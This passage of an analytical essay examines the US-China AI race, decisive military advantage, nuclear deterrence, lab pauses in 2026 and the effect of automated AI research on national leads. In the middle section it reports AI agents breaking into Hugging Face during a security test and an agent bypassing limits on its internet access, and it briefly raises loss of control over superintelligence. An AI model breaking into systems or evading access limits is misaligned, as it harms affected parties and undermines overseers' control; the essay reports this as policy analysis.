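In that last case, the "declining" country could be China, which might be improving every year and still fear that the United States was about to gain a lead it could not close. The country leading in AI can therefore be the rising power in Powell's sense, and widening its lead may make that country less safe.

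### Could AI bring a decisive advantage?

A decisive advantage would let one country impose its will on all the others, including those with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would provide this advantage only if it improved military power in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating.

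Hendrycks and colleagues describe some ways AI might undermine a country's nuclear deterrent. It might find missile submarines by making the oceans "transparent", locate every mobile launcher on land, or run an effective missile defence. They distinguish this from a lesser advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure but leave its nuclear forces intact. The lesser advantage seems much easier to achieve and would still matter a great deal to the victim.

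There are good reasons to doubt the full version. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such weapons even if a superintelligence had designed them. A country that fears its submarines are vulnerable can add decoys or build more launchers. Other sceptics expect spies to copy any breakthrough before it matters. A country also has to manufacture new weapons and train people to use them, however clever the design. The United States spent heavily on a missile shield in the 1980s but never built one that could stop a full Soviet attack.

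On the other hand, people can't easily predict what an AI much smarter than they are could invent. If Chinese leaders merely suspected that an American AI could disarm them, they might be quicker to launch their own weapons in a crisis.

Katzke and Futerman's main argument is that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence would let the winner dominate everyone, rivals have a strong reason to attack before it is ready. If it could defeat a superpower's army, losing control of it would endanger the country that built it as much as its rivals. And the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. A country would have to avoid all three dangers to gain anything from the race.

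On one view, a country can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't realise what is at stake, if it keeps the project secret, or if its rivals think they can win. Whether rivals think they can win depends on the size of the lead. A close follower that expects to win has little reason to attack, but then the leader can't count on winning. A clear lead makes the leader more likely to win but also gives the follower more reason to stop it.

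The argument is persuasive to someone who accepts both premises, but much less so to a government that wants better AI for ordinary commercial and military reasons. Katzke and Futerman accept that such a government can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

Whether China is in such a race is disputed. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign of it and think the story of a two-sided race comes mostly from Americans, including companies that stand to gain from it. They warn that this story could become self-fulfilling. But China's newest five-year plan does treat AGI as a goal in its own right, and a secret programme would leave few public signs. Rendall and colleagues also note that Washington's willingness to sell H200 chips to China is odd for a country that believes it is in a race for survival.

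### Did a lead buy caution in 2026?

The events of 2026 allow a rough test of Aschenbrenner's idea that a lead gives its owner room to be careful. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it rewrote that policy, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the clearest evidence for the idea, because a company put the link between its lead and its caution in writing. The competitor could also be American, so a national lead over China might not be enough to make Anthropic pause.

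The actual pauses fit the idea less well. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's agents bypassed limits on its internet access, and OpenAI suspended work on its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

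An incident, rather than a comfortable lead, seems to have prompted each pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were tied at the top of the Artificial Analysis index in early September. A two-week pause also uses only about a tenth of a five-month lead over China. The national lead may have made these pauses easier to accept, but they don't show that a company would give up most of such a lead for safety.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

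Amodei's first proposal was to let outside evaluators work inside the laboratories. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it. Neither needed a lead over the other to do this, since hosting an evaluator barely slows a company down. Deliberately slowing development would set it back much more. By late November Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, so the call to slow down had not stopped new models, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored its own advice.

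The American lead had not made President Trump's government much more cautious, and he used it as a reason to keep going. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States leads China and will stay ahead. On 29 September he signed an accord with six companies about internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

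After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Neither agreed to slow down. In November, Washington also brought in its rule against Chinese companies using American chips remotely. A government can restrict a rival and talk to it at the same time, and a channel for reporting incidents is useful however large the lead is. But Powell's problem remains, because talks about incidents don't stop either country from using its future strength.

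### AI that does AI research

A lead of a few months would matter far more if AI could do the research that produces better AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI, each as good as a top researcher and 100 times as fast. Even if they made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

Suppose AI makes research ten times faster, and the leader reaches this stage five months before the follower. In those five months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 50 months at the old speed. When the follower reaches the same stage, it is still five months behind by the calendar, but the gap in ability is ten times what it was. If both then work at the new speed, the gap stays at that size. It keeps growing only if the leader's AI continues to speed up its own research, or if the follower has too few chips to match the leader's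 pace.

AI laboratories report fast progress towards automating AI research. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its products and systems in May 2026. It also said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, although people supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. In September OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028.

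These shares don't translate directly into speed. If AI does a fraction $a$ of the work in no time at all and people do the rest as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

If AI takes over 26% of the work, measured by how long it used to take, the work can go at most 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold increase would need AI to take over at least 90%. Writing 80% of the code is well short of that, because researchers also decide what to try, wait for experiments and work out what the results mean.

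Outside evidence suggests that those other steps are still difficult for AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. OpenAI's system still needed human help in more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in ordinary programming, where AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

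Epoch's index of the best models has also risen at a fairly steady rate since September 2024. If AI had already made research several times faster, the index would probably be rising faster by now. But each improvement may be harder than the last, and progress might have slowed without AI's help.

Automated research would also change which inputs matter, because a country with more chips could run more agents that do a researcher's job. The table starts from the estimated number of 2025 NeurIPS authors working in each country and gives the United States ten units of compute to China's one, roughly the ratio Abiri reports. The number of researchers each unit can replace is pure guesswork.

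| Researchers that one unit of compute replaces | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,800 | 10,400 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 18,800 | 11,400 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 108,800 | 20,400 | 5.3 |

China's larger number of researchers is an advantage in the first row of the table and makes almost no difference in the last. If AI develops this way, chip controls will become more valuable and immigration policy less so. But the table assumes that every chip runs research agents, whereas companies also need chips to run experiments and serve customers. It also assumes that researchers are interchangeable. One person with good judgement who directs a thousand agents could be worth more than before, so losing that person to a rival would hurt more. A government that turns researchers away today because it expects machines to replace them is betting that the replacement will happen soon.

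So far, having ten times as much computing power has given the United States a lead of only months. Automation could widen that lead within a few years, and this would be one of the rare shifts in power fast enough to meet Powell's condition. A rival that could estimate the number of chips in American data centres might see the shift coming and have a reason to act before it was complete.
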